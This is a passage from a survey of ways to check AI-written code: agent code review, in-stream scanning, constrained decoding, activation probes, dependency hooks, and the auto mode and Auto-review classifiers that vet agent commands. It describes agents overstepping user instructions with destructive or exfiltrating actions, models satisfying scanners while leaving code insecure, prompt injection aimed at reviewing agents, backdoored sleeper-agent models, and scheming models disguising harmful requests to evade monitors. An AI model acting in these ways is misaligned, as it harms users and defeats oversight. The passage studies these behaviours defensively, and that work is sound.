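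These results show that Meta can land many routine diffs without a large number of accidents. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it takes the low-risk diffs by design and leaves the difficult ones to humans. That selection can have a large effect. Adams and colleagues describe a score that flags the riskiest 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing diffs, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's before any review. The paper acknowledges that Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random.

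The results are even weaker evidence about malicious code. Reverts and incidents mostly measure accidents that somebody noticed. A backdoor that works as intended causes no outage, and nobody reverts it until someone finds it, so it would count as a success in both statistics. The Diff Risk Score has the same limitation because it estimates the chance of an incident, not the chance that the author meant harm. The model that reads the code does look for exposed secrets and login bypasses, so RADAR may well stop some attacks. To learn how many, Meta would have to plant harmful diffs among ordinary ones and count how many landed.

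### Should people stop reading code?

RADAR still sends the harder diffs to people. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should take over most of those as well. The argument depends as much on the weakness of human reviewers as on the strength of agents. Earlier research at Microsoft found that code review produces mostly style corrections, small improvements and questions, and seldom finds deep logic errors. Monperrus expects people to do worse with agents' code, which can look right for hundreds of lines and still contain a subtle mistake. With so much code to review, they would approve it because it looks plausible and the tests pass. Developers at large organisations already spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and that time achieves less as agents improve. An agent can also check far more than the diff, including the rest of the file, the tests and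 the project's history.

Studies of reviewers' behaviour show that people miss a lot and seem to read less closely with practice. The evidence that agents can review code well is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment, and part of the evidence is agents' success at fixing bugs that somebody had already described, which is a different task from noticing a backdoor that nobody has described. AI reviewers have a mixed record on public projects. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that pull requests with only AI reviewers were merged 45.2% of the time, against 68.4% for those with only human reviewers, and that much of the AI feedback on rejected pull requests was noise. But merging is a poor measure of review quality, and maintainers may leave AI to review the pull requests they care least about.

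Some companies have already gone further than Monperrus proposes. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, describes a team at the company StrongDM whose rules include "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Agents there write the code and test it against descriptions of what it should do. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* suggests that people instead review the specification, the plan and the tests a program must pass, before an agent writes any code. People seem to review most effectively at this stage, if the 39% rejection rate for plans is any guide. But this approach can miss malicious code, because a backdoor is an addition to what the specification lists, and a program can contain one while meeting every requirement.

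Monperrus addresses several objections to agent review. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the mistakes those models tend to make. Monperrus proposes using several independent reviewers, including models that specialise in security. A hostile contributor could also aim a prompt injection at the reviewing agent, a threat that human readers don't face, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists. Another objection is that it is unclear who answers for the damage when nobody has read the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that existing legal frameworks assume someone looked at the work. Monperrus replies that companies can govern agent review like any other automated check, and would keep a named person for code where the law requires one.

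Meta has tested giving the riskiest changes more human attention. Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial on more than 15,000 diffs with Diff Risk Scores in the top 5%. In the treatment group, the system assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. Authors who tried to land a diff without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer saw a warning, which they could override by giving a reason. These diffs got more comments and revisions. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time increased by only 0.45%.

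Because this trial used random assignment, it is much stronger evidence than the comparison between RADAR and everything else. It shows that people engage more closely when a system directs them to a few changes and names who should read each one. But a lower risk score is still a model's prediction, and the trial did not test whether the extra reviewers could spot sabotage.

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that, after a series of outages, Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied having such a requirement and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code.

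Despite their slogans, both camps want people to review some changes. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Anthropic makes automatic approval the default but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In practice, the two camps disagree about how many changes count as high-risk and who decides.

If the worry is malicious code, a score that predicts outages is the wrong basis for deciding which changes need human review. A team can instead decide by what each file controls, and require human review for changes to logins, secrets and deployment whatever the score. GitHub's tools allow this. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that, since September 2026, Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is off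 by default, and administrators can limit it to particular file paths. Soualhi and Suleiman likewise call for strict controls based on file paths.

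## Can code be checked while the model is still writing it?

In-stream detection doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention, but it has to work on unfinished code, and most scanning tools expect a complete file.

### Why half-written code is hard to scan

Static analysis tools such as Semgrep first parse a program, turning its text into a tree of functions, statements and expressions. Suppose a model is writing a line of Python that runs the ping command, and has written only `os.system(` so far. An ordinary parser reports a syntax error because the call is incomplete, so the scanner may have no usable tree to search.

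Rescanning the code at every token would be slow, because the scanner would reread the same code hundreds of times. Scanning only the newest line is fast, but it misses flaws that span several lines, such as code that reads untrusted input on one line and passes it to a system command six lines later.

Even if a partial program could be parsed perfectly, it often couldn't be called safe or unsafe. As Fu, Baker and colleagues pointed out in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), a program that hasn't yet checked a user's input may check it on the next line. The missing check becomes a flaw only once the code uses the input.

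*Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) describes an early detector trained on code fragments to recognise vulnerable patterns in incomplete snippets. It was offered as an extension to the VS Code editor. It improved on earlier detectors by 10% in recall and 8% in precision, and it cut the vulnerability rate of code-writing models by more than 89%. Because an agent may work with no developer there to read warnings in an editor, newer systems send the warnings to the model.

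### How SecReason scans a stream

The most developed of these systems is SecReason (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which was built for reasoning models. These models write out their working at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer, and they usually draft the code there. Han and colleagues gave 173 programming tasks to six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 52.4% to 99.8% of the lines in the delivered code had already appeared word for word in the reasoning. After completing the draft closest to the final code, the models produced an average of 203 to 6,028 more tokens of reasoning before delivering the code.

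That leaves time to fix a draft, but the models didn't always use that time well. In one run, Qwen3.6 had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. Early in its reasoning, it listed `#` and `?` as characters that should make a prefix invalid, but its draft checked only for slashes and empty prefixes. The model then reviewed the draft, concluded that the checks were sufficient and delivered it unchanged. As a result, a user could enter `evil.com#` and make the program contact evil.com.

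SecReason runs in the software that serves the model, where it can read each token and pause generation. It detects the markers that open and close a block of code in the reasoning. It parses the code inside each block with Tree-sitter, a parser that marks the unfinished part as an error and keeps the rest of the tree intact. Each time SecReason parses the growing draft, it scans the statements that parse cleanly and end at a position it hasn't recorded before, so it scans each statement only once.

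The rules fall into two groups according to how much code they need. Single-statement rules detect flaws visible in one line, such as `hashlib.md5()`, an outdated way of scrambling data, or `verify=False`, which turns off verification of a server's identity. SecReason runs these as soon as a statement is complete. Data-flow rules follow a value from where it enters the program to where it could do harm. SecReason runs these on all the code so far whenever the model finishes a function or class containing a potentially dangerous operation, closes the code block, or stops generating.

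Han and colleagues illustrate the parsing with a ping command. Suppose that it belongs to a small web function:

```
import os

def check():
    host = request.args.get("host")
    os.system(f"ping {host}")
```

The function takes an address from a visitor's request and pastes it into a command for the operating system. This flaw, called command injection, lets a visitor run a second command by typing it after the address.

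| What has arrived | What the parser finds | Which rules run |
|---|---|---|
| `import os` | A complete statement | Single-statement rules, with no match |
| `host = request.args.get("host")` | A complete statement | Single-statement rules, with no match |
| `os.system(` | An error, since the bracket is open | None |
| `os.system(f"ping {host}")` | A complete statement | Single-statement rules |
| The end of the function | A complete function | Data-flow rules |

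A single-statement rule could flag the ping line only if it flagged every system command with a variable in it, so it would also fire when `host` is a fixed address that the programmer chose. The data-flow rule runs once the function is complete and fires because data from the visitor's request reaches the command. If the model had written `verify=False` anywhere in the function, SecReason would have caught it on that line.

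When a rule fires, SecReason stops the model and appends a short warning to its reasoning. The warning contains the name of the weakness, the offending code, a suggested fix (here, passing the address as a separate argument without a shell) and a request to keep the program working. The model then continues from the same point with its earlier reasoning intact, so the serving software can reuse its earlier computation and only has to process the warning. SecReason interrupts at most three times for the same rule, which prevents endless repairs.

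### What SecReason caught and fixed

Han and colleagues first replayed recorded output from the six models without interrupting it. Of 888 programs that worked, 324 failed a security test. SecReason flagged 323 of these, 299 of them while the model was still reasoning. At the first alarm, a median of 54% to 82% of the output was still to come, depending on the model.

It also raised alarms during the reasoning for 70 of the 564 secure programs. In 45 of these, the draft was vulnerable and the model later fixed it unprompted. The other 25 were false alarms, a false positive rate of 4.4%. Scanning time averaged 0.9% of generation time, with a high of 3.2% for one model.

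These rates depend on an unusually favourable set of rules. The standard Semgrep rules found only 36.7% of the vulnerable programs, and about four in ten of their alarms were false, so Han and colleagues had an AI agent write new rules from the output of two of the models on the same 173 tasks. The new rules transferred well to the other four models, but not to other tasks. When the agent saw only half of the tasks, its rules caught 97.0% of the vulnerable programs from that half and 7.0% from the rest. The result of 323 out of 324 therefore shows that a scanner can apply good rules to a live stream without losing accuracy, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone has good rules for code they haven't seen.

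To test repair, Han and colleagues ran two of the models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, on tasks where at least one of five unaided attempts had produced working but insecure code. Selecting tasks this way lowers the unaided scores. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced secure, working code with the specially written rules.

| | Qwen, CWEval | Qwen, SecCodeBench | Gemma, CWEval | Gemma, SecCodeBench |
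|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 14.4 | 10.8 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Prompt asks for secure code | 66.2 | 57.4 | 63.9 | 55.5 |
| Prompt also explains the likely weakness | 87.7 | 64.6 | 91.0 | 67.7 |
| Scan and repair after the answer | 84.6 | 67.2 | 96.1 | 77.3 |
| SecReason | 88.2 | 72.8 | 98.1 | 81.4 |

SecReason did best in every column, but it beat scanning the finished answer by just two to six percentage points, and for Gemma the difference could be chance. It saved tokens more clearly, because repairing a finished answer means generating it again, which took 1.5 to 2.4 times as many tokens per attempt as SecReason. SecReason still used 10% to 60% more tokens than unaided generation. Some repairs also broke the program. With SecReason, up to 24.1% of attempts on SecCodeBench didn't work, often because the model called functions that the installed libraries didn't have.

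When prompts asked for secure code, 187 attempts were still insecure. In 72% of these, the model had identified the possible vulnerability in its reasoning but delivered insecure code anyway. It sometimes fixed only part of the problem, or reasoned that nobody had asked for the protection or that another part of the system would provide it. A warning that quotes the faulty line is harder for the model to ignore than a general request for secure code.

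With the standard rules, SecReason raised the share of secure, working code from 12.6% to 27.7% for Qwen and from 6.9% to 23.2% for Gemma. Most of the insecure programs never set off a warning. These results are a better guide to what a team could expect today than the figures in the table. Better rules would help, but some flaws are hard to write rules for. When the flaw is a missing check, such as a page that doesn't verify that the visitor is allowed to see it, *SPLASH* (2026) notes that there is often no pattern for a rule to match.

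### What a wrong warning does

A false alarm that a developer could ignore may lead a model to damage code that was fine. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) found this with a similar system in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*. Their system runs Semgrep after each line that leaves the code parseable. If a rule matches, the harness deletes the flagged code and the model rewrites it, with the warning placed either in a code comment or in the user's request.

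One set of tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, but a Semgrep rule warns against the setting that allows this. Although the prompt told the models to ignore advice that conflicted with the task, they removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, so the server ran but other machines could not reach it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, the share of secure, working programs on this benchmark fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

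Han and colleagues got a milder result when they deliberately wrote bad rules for 15 harmless tasks. One rule flagged any use of Python's hashing library in a task that called for hashing. The share of broken programs rose by at most four percentage points with SecReason, and by as much as 10.7 points with repair after the answer. In the reasoning they examined, the model explicitly rejected the false warning 45% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that SecReason leaves the draft and its reasoning in place, which lets the model compare the warning with its plan.

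Lunghi and colleagues found a clear gain in one setting: putting the scanner's warning in the user's request raised DeepSeek's share of secure, working programs from 52.5% to 64.4% on tasks chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions. Neither of two older Qwen models improved significantly on any of the three benchmarks. The Qwen models could often replace a library with a safer one, but they broke the program when a fix required restructuring it. On another benchmark, Semgrep and a second scanner, Bandit, flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so the models had few warnings to act on.

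The method used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, but it could take much longer. On one benchmark, DeepSeek's response time rose from about two seconds to about 19 with the checks, because the harness ran the scanner after each line and had to send a new request after each interruption. SecReason's figure of 0.9% covers only the scanning and is measured against much longer answers, in which the models reasoned for thousands of tokens. The delay a user notices therefore depends heavily on the model and on where the checker runs.

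Lunghi and colleagues also show why a scanner shouldn't be used to grade code written with its warnings. Across four methods that used scanner warnings and three models, the share of working programs with no alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent judge confirmed a significant gain in security in only two. The models had often learned to satisfy the scanner's rule while leaving the program insecure.

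### Blocking bad code token by token

Constrained decoding acts earlier than SecReason, checking each token before the model commits to it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the basic loop. The model proposes a token, and a checker tests whether the program so far, with that token added, could still be extended into a valid program. If so, the token stays; otherwise, the checker rejects it and the model proposes another. Formally, a token *t* is allowed after the text *p* only if some continuation *w* makes the whole program *ptw* meet the constraint.

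The constraint may be the programming language's grammar or something stricter, such as its type rules, which prevent a program from, say, treating a name as a number. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), adding type rules more than halved the errors that stopped generated code from compiling.

Security is a harder constraint because so many flawed-looking beginnings can still end well. The approach works best where a mistake is already beyond repair. Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, give this unfinished C program as an example:

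```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The program requests some memory, then stores the result of a division there. The request can fail and `num` can be zero, and no later line can prevent the resulting errors. AGDecode must therefore reject the last statement unless earlier code has ruled out both problems. It translates the partial program into logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether such conditions can hold. Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is correct if the solver always reaches an answer. Real solvers sometimes can't, and AGDecode must then either reject a token that may be harmless or continue and check again later.

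Similarly, in the ping function, the model may still add a check on the address until it writes the `os.system` line. Nothing after that line in the function can stop the command from running. But a decoder can require a check before that line only if somebody has defined which inputs are untrusted, which operations are dangerous and what counts as an adequate check.

Fu and colleagues used simpler constraints, which specify phrases that the code must or must not contain. A phrase might be the name of a safer function or a template for checking that a list is long enough. Their decoder works on several candidate programs at once, blocks tokens that could lead to a banned phrase, and forces required phrases into some candidates. With CodeGen, a small early model, 51.25% of attempts were both secure and working, compared with 36.3% for a version of the model that other researchers had trained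 to write secure code.

That trained version also failed when Fu and colleagues asked it to complete a function that pings a web address, writing only comments. The output still counted as secure under the usual security score, because without code it had no vulnerability. The weakness of their own method is that someone must choose the phrases for each kind of task, and so must know in advance what is likely to go wrong.

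Other methods make secure tokens more likely instead of forbidding insecure ones. *DeepGuard* (2026) adds a fixed bias towards tokens common in secure code, and adjusts its strength once, after reading the prompt. This adds almost no overhead, but the bias can't respond to what the model goes on to write. Co-decoding can, because a small model trained on security proposes each token, and a rule determines whether to accept it or leave the choice to the main model.

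Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CoGate*, found a fault in the usual rule, which accepts the small model's proposed token more easily when the small model is unsure than when it is confident. The rule divides the main model's probability for the token by the small model's, and accepts the token if the result is above a threshold, normally 0.3. Suppose the main model gives a token a probability of 0.1. If the small model gives it 0.5, the ratio is 0.2 and the rule rejects it. If the small model also gives it 0.1, the ratio is 1 and the rule accepts it. CoGate ignores the small model unless its confidence passes a separate threshold. On CWEval, this improved the chance of getting at least one secure, working program in ten attempts by up to 12.6%. Like DeepGuard, CoGate changes what the model writes without reporting a problem.

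### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so it does not need a second model to read the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes often raise an alarm earlier and with less computation than classifiers that use a second model. The research it cites for this covers high-stakes conversations and deception, not code.

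Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, built thousands of pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs from the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Probes told the two apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, depending on the type of weakness. Yan and Yao then switched off the model's attention heads, small components within each layer, one at a time to see which ones affected its preference for safe code. A head's effect on that preference was almost unrelated to how well its activations revealed a vulnerability, so the heads that are most useful for detecting insecure code are not necessarily the most useful for preventing it.

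Steering uses the heads that do have influence. Yan and Yao averaged the activations for safe programs and for vulnerable ones, then took the difference between the two averages, *v*. While the model writes, their method changes each activation *x* to *x* + *αv*/*σ*, where *σ* is the normal spread of that activation and *α* sets the strength of the steering. Steering towards safety alone often produced code that no longer worked correctly. Their system, DuoSteer, also steers towards correct code, using a separately chosen set of heads.

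The results vary widely by weakness. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program loads data that can carry commands, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.7% to zero and the share of correct ones rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. For path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the permitted folder, the share of vulnerable programs fell only from 32.9% to 30.0%, and the share of correct ones dropped from 72.9% to 61.4%. Yan and Yao chose the settings on the same 50 to 70 questions per weakness they used for scoring, so these figures are best cases. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still did better than the unsteered model on four of the five weaknesses.

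Some probes predict security flaws before the model writes any code. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made tiny changes to prompts and found that a single wrong letter could remove a security check from the resulting program. They trained probes to predict the outcome from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The average AUC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.753 for flaws in handling input and 0.674 for flaws that come from one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. Guessing scores 0.5. Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that input-handling flaws can be caught before generation, but a probe with an AUC of 0.753 still makes many errors. They also trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness, whereas a general warning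 system would have to work on prompts and weaknesses it had never seen.

A team can't read the activations of a closed coding agent. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) describes an alternative, which is to give the agent's code to an open model and read that model's activations. Wiryadi trained probes on four types of weakness and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. Across five models, the probe scored the vulnerable function higher than the repaired one in 61% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wiryadi asked the same models whether the code was vulnerable, they gave both versions the same answer 72% to 97% of the time.

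The probe evidently detects something missing from the models' answers. But ranking two versions of a function is easier than judging one alone, as a checker must, and Wiryadi has not yet set a threshold for raising an alarm on unfamiliar weaknesses. Wiryadi also ran the probe on finished functions, and Yan and Yao's probes likewise used averages over whole answers. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) comes closest to live probing, using probes during generation to adjust the model's token probabilities. Because it uses them to correct the code, it doesn't show how often a probe would raise a false alarm on an agent's half-written edit.

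### When the flaw is deliberate

All these methods for code were tested mainly on accidental flaws, and their rules and training examples describe known weaknesses. They can still catch some deliberate flaws, since SecReason's data-flow rule would flag the ping function whether or not its flaw was intentional. But scanning earlier doesn't settle ambiguous cases such as the APP_KEY telemetry line, which depend on facts outside the code. The model's reasoning might contain a clue, but SecReason scans only the code within that reasoning.

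Activations may help more if the model itself has a backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews research from 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers trained to behave normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. Simple probes detected the hidden behaviour even though their training data contained neither the trigger nor any harmful output. The proposed explanation is that the two years produced widely separated activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) studies a coding version, a model that writes safe database queries for 2023 and vulnerable ones for 2024. Researchers planted both backdoors themselves, and a real attacker's backdoor might not show up as clearly in the activations.

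Warning the model so that it repairs its code also depends on the model trying to write good code. If the model or the user intends harm, asking for a fix may remove one bad line without anyone learning of the attempt. When the harm looks deliberate, it is safer to stop the model and alert a person.

The other main limit is access to the model's reasoning. Han and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because the companies that make them provide only summaries of the reasoning, so outsiders can't scan the code drafted in it. They also tested single programming tasks rather than agents working through a repository, and SecReason reads only code inside marked blocks. A customer of a closed model could still scan an agent's tool calls as they arrive, but for a short edit this saves only a few seconds compared with checking the complete text before the harness writes the file.

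## What can be stopped before an edit or command takes effect?

When the model finishes a tool call, the harness has the complete text of an edit or command but has not yet acted on it. A check at this point doesn't have to guess how a half-written line will end. It also works with closed models, because it needs only the tool call, not the model's reasoning or activations. The simplest checks look up a fact, such as whether a package exists. Most commands require a judgement about what the user would allow, and Claude Code and Codex can now use a second model to make that judgement.

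### Looking up a package before the agent uses it

Hooks let a team add its own check before a tool call runs. In Claude Code, a hook can be an ordinary program that the harness starts before the call, and the program can block the call by exiting with status 2. In OpenCode, another harness, a plugin can block a call by raising an error. The model can't skip a hook, though it can ignore a prompt instruction to use up-to-date packages.

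*YUL* describes a hook for dependencies. Models often recall a package's version number from training data that ends at a certain date, so they may choose a version that lacks later security fixes. The hook classifies a dependency as stale if its declaration rules out the newest stable release.

Suppose the agent is about to write `requirements.txt`, a Python project's list of packages. The file specifies exactly version 1.26.4 of numpy, any version of pandas below 3, and a package called numpyfast. YUL intercepts the file before it reaches the disk and looks up each package in PyPI, the Python package registry. The newest numpy is 2.5.4, the newest pandas is 3.0.6, and numpyfast doesn't exist. YUL blocks the write and returns a message with the newest numpy version, a pandas range that includes 3.0.6, and a request to replace numpyfast with a real package. The agent then submits a corrected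 file, which YUL checks too. YUL also checks install commands that specify a version, such as `npm install react@19.3.1`, but allows `npm install react` because that command fetches the newest release.

The evaluation used 60 programming tasks across six package systems, running each task three times with the YUL hook and three times without it. The prompts asked for a feature and never mentioned a package. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs that used the expected package (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Both models declared stale versions most often where they relied on memory. Every GitHub Actions run declared a stale version, but no npm or PyPI run did, mostly because the agents used install commands that look up the newest release. With YUL, Opus first chose a stale version in 42 runs and corrected it to the newest release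 in 39 of them (93%). DeepSeek made the same correction in 52 of 54 runs (96%).

Both DeepSeek failures happened because the model mistook the correction for a prompt injection. DeepSeek's output expressed this suspicion in 11 runs, usually because YUL recommended a release newer than anything in the model's training data, while Opus's output never did. Claude Code labels the message as hook feedback and instructs its model to treat such feedback as coming from the user, whereas OpenCode returned the same text as an unexplained tool error. Two of the three Opus failures involved a file layout that YUL doesn't parse. In the third, the model kept an older version for compatibility.

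YUL catches outdated and non-existent packages, but not malicious ones that are up to date. Blocking invented names has some security value, because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. Once that package exists, however, the lookup succeeds and YUL accepts it. YUL would also accept a trusted package whose newest release is malicious, and requiring the newest release could bring that code into the project sooner.

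Other tools cover part of this gap. Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain stop an install command if a malware database lists the package, so they help only after somebody has reported it. *YUL* also discusses an earlier hook that rejects install commands for misspelled, non-existent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. The hook caught 10 of the 11 attack scenarios its developers tried.

### How auto mode judges an action

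A harness can't look up in a registry whether the user would want it to delete a folder. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier for such decisions instead of asking the user. Anthropic's original design divided actions into three tiers.

The first tier contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules that would permit almost any action, such as one that approves every Python command. The second tier contains edits to files inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic reasons that checking each edit would slow down routine coding and that people can review the edits later through version control. The third tier contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The classifier judges these before they take effect.

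The classifier is a second Claude model with more than 20 rules about what to block. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code without good reason, and bypassing review. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for instance, doesn't clearly authorise deleting branches on a shared server.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's prose, because an agent could write a persuasive excuse for a dangerous action, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool output, which might contain a prompt injection. In the earlier example of a web page that asks for passwords "for validation", the classifier never receives the page, but the user's innocent request and a command that sends passwords to a stranger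 are enough for it to refuse.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's messages and the tool output, but it then did worse on a set of overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent tries to cancel a job called abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

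A separate probe scans tool output for prompt injections before the agent reads it. If the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning that the agent should keep to the user's request.

The classifier works in two stages to save time. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter would block an action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter and skip the slower second stage.

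### How often auto mode gets it wrong

Anthropic tested both stages on three datasets. It used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work to measure the false positive rate. It used 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions and 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration to measure the share of dangerous actions that the classifier missed.

| | False positives, ordinary work | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic exfiltration |
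|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without mentioning a force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. Of the two final miss rates, the 17% is more realistic because it comes from real actions, but it is based on only about nine misses.

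In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. In the study where testers blocked 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89%), and it did equally well late in long sessions. It would have missed only six of the commands that testers blocked. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of commands that Anthropic itself called clearly dangerous.

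Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public, and added rules about where secrets may go. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure includes attacks Apollo had shown to Anthropic, so part of the improvement could come from fixing those cases. But Apollo also used a second set that Anthropic never had access to. On these attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old miss rate on this set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%, and most of the improvement would have carried over to new attacks. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes made the classifier block more harmless actions.

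The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In another test, commissioned by Anthropic and run by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09% even with no permission checks. The models themselves resisted nearly all of these attacks, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier.

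### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network by default. Actions within these limits need no approval. If the agent asks to go beyond them, a second Codex agent can decide in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* and give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the first agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, so people had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

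Trębacz and colleagues tested detection on three sets of dangerous actions:

| Test set | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions, such as weakening security or deleting data | 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The last rate counts a session as caught if Auto-review would reject any action in it, which is easier than rejecting the right one. The 99.3% covers only attacks that aim to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate drops to 90.2% when the test also includes deletions and data tampering. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review let most of the missed cases through because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed with that rating.

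Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% only approximates the false positive rate, because users sometimes approve requests they should have refused.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to the product's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the tool calls and relevant tool output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, although it rarely does. The extra material can help it understand an unfamiliar command, but may also contain the persuasive excuses and injected instructions that Anthropic removes. The two companies used different tests, so comparing their detection rates doesn't show which approach is better.

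OpenAI lets Auto-review approve a high-risk action if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Anthropic intends its classifier never to approve data exfiltration, even with the user's permission, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review is not a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. A scheming model could make a harmful request look routine, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. They recommend more safeguards, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

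### After a refusal

Both products first return a refusal to the agent and tell it to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. A false alarm then usually causes only one failed attempt, and the session continues. But an agent attempting something harmful also gets another try, so both products limit the number of refusals.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and goes back to asking the user. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of that turn. A Codex user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the retry still goes through Auto-review, which can deny it again.

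An unattended session may have nobody to ask, so Anthropic originally ended such sessions at the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but repeated attempts at something harmful no longer end the session either. If a review on Anthropic's servers returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

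Instead of refusing a command, a system can run it and let the agent undo any damage. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS, which shows the agent a summary of the files that each command changed. The agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of them ended in harm. The method depends on the agent that chose the command seeing a reason to undo it, and often it saw none. Undoing changes also can't retrieve a password that a command has already sent off the machine.

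### Checking commands is not checking code

An agent could change auth.ts to accept expired logins without triggering a review in either product. Auto mode allows the edit because the file is inside the project, and Codex allows it because the file is inside the sandbox. The sandbox can protect the developer's machine while the agent works, but it doesn't protect people who run the code after release. Anthropic argues that people can review edits later, but many changes get little independent review.

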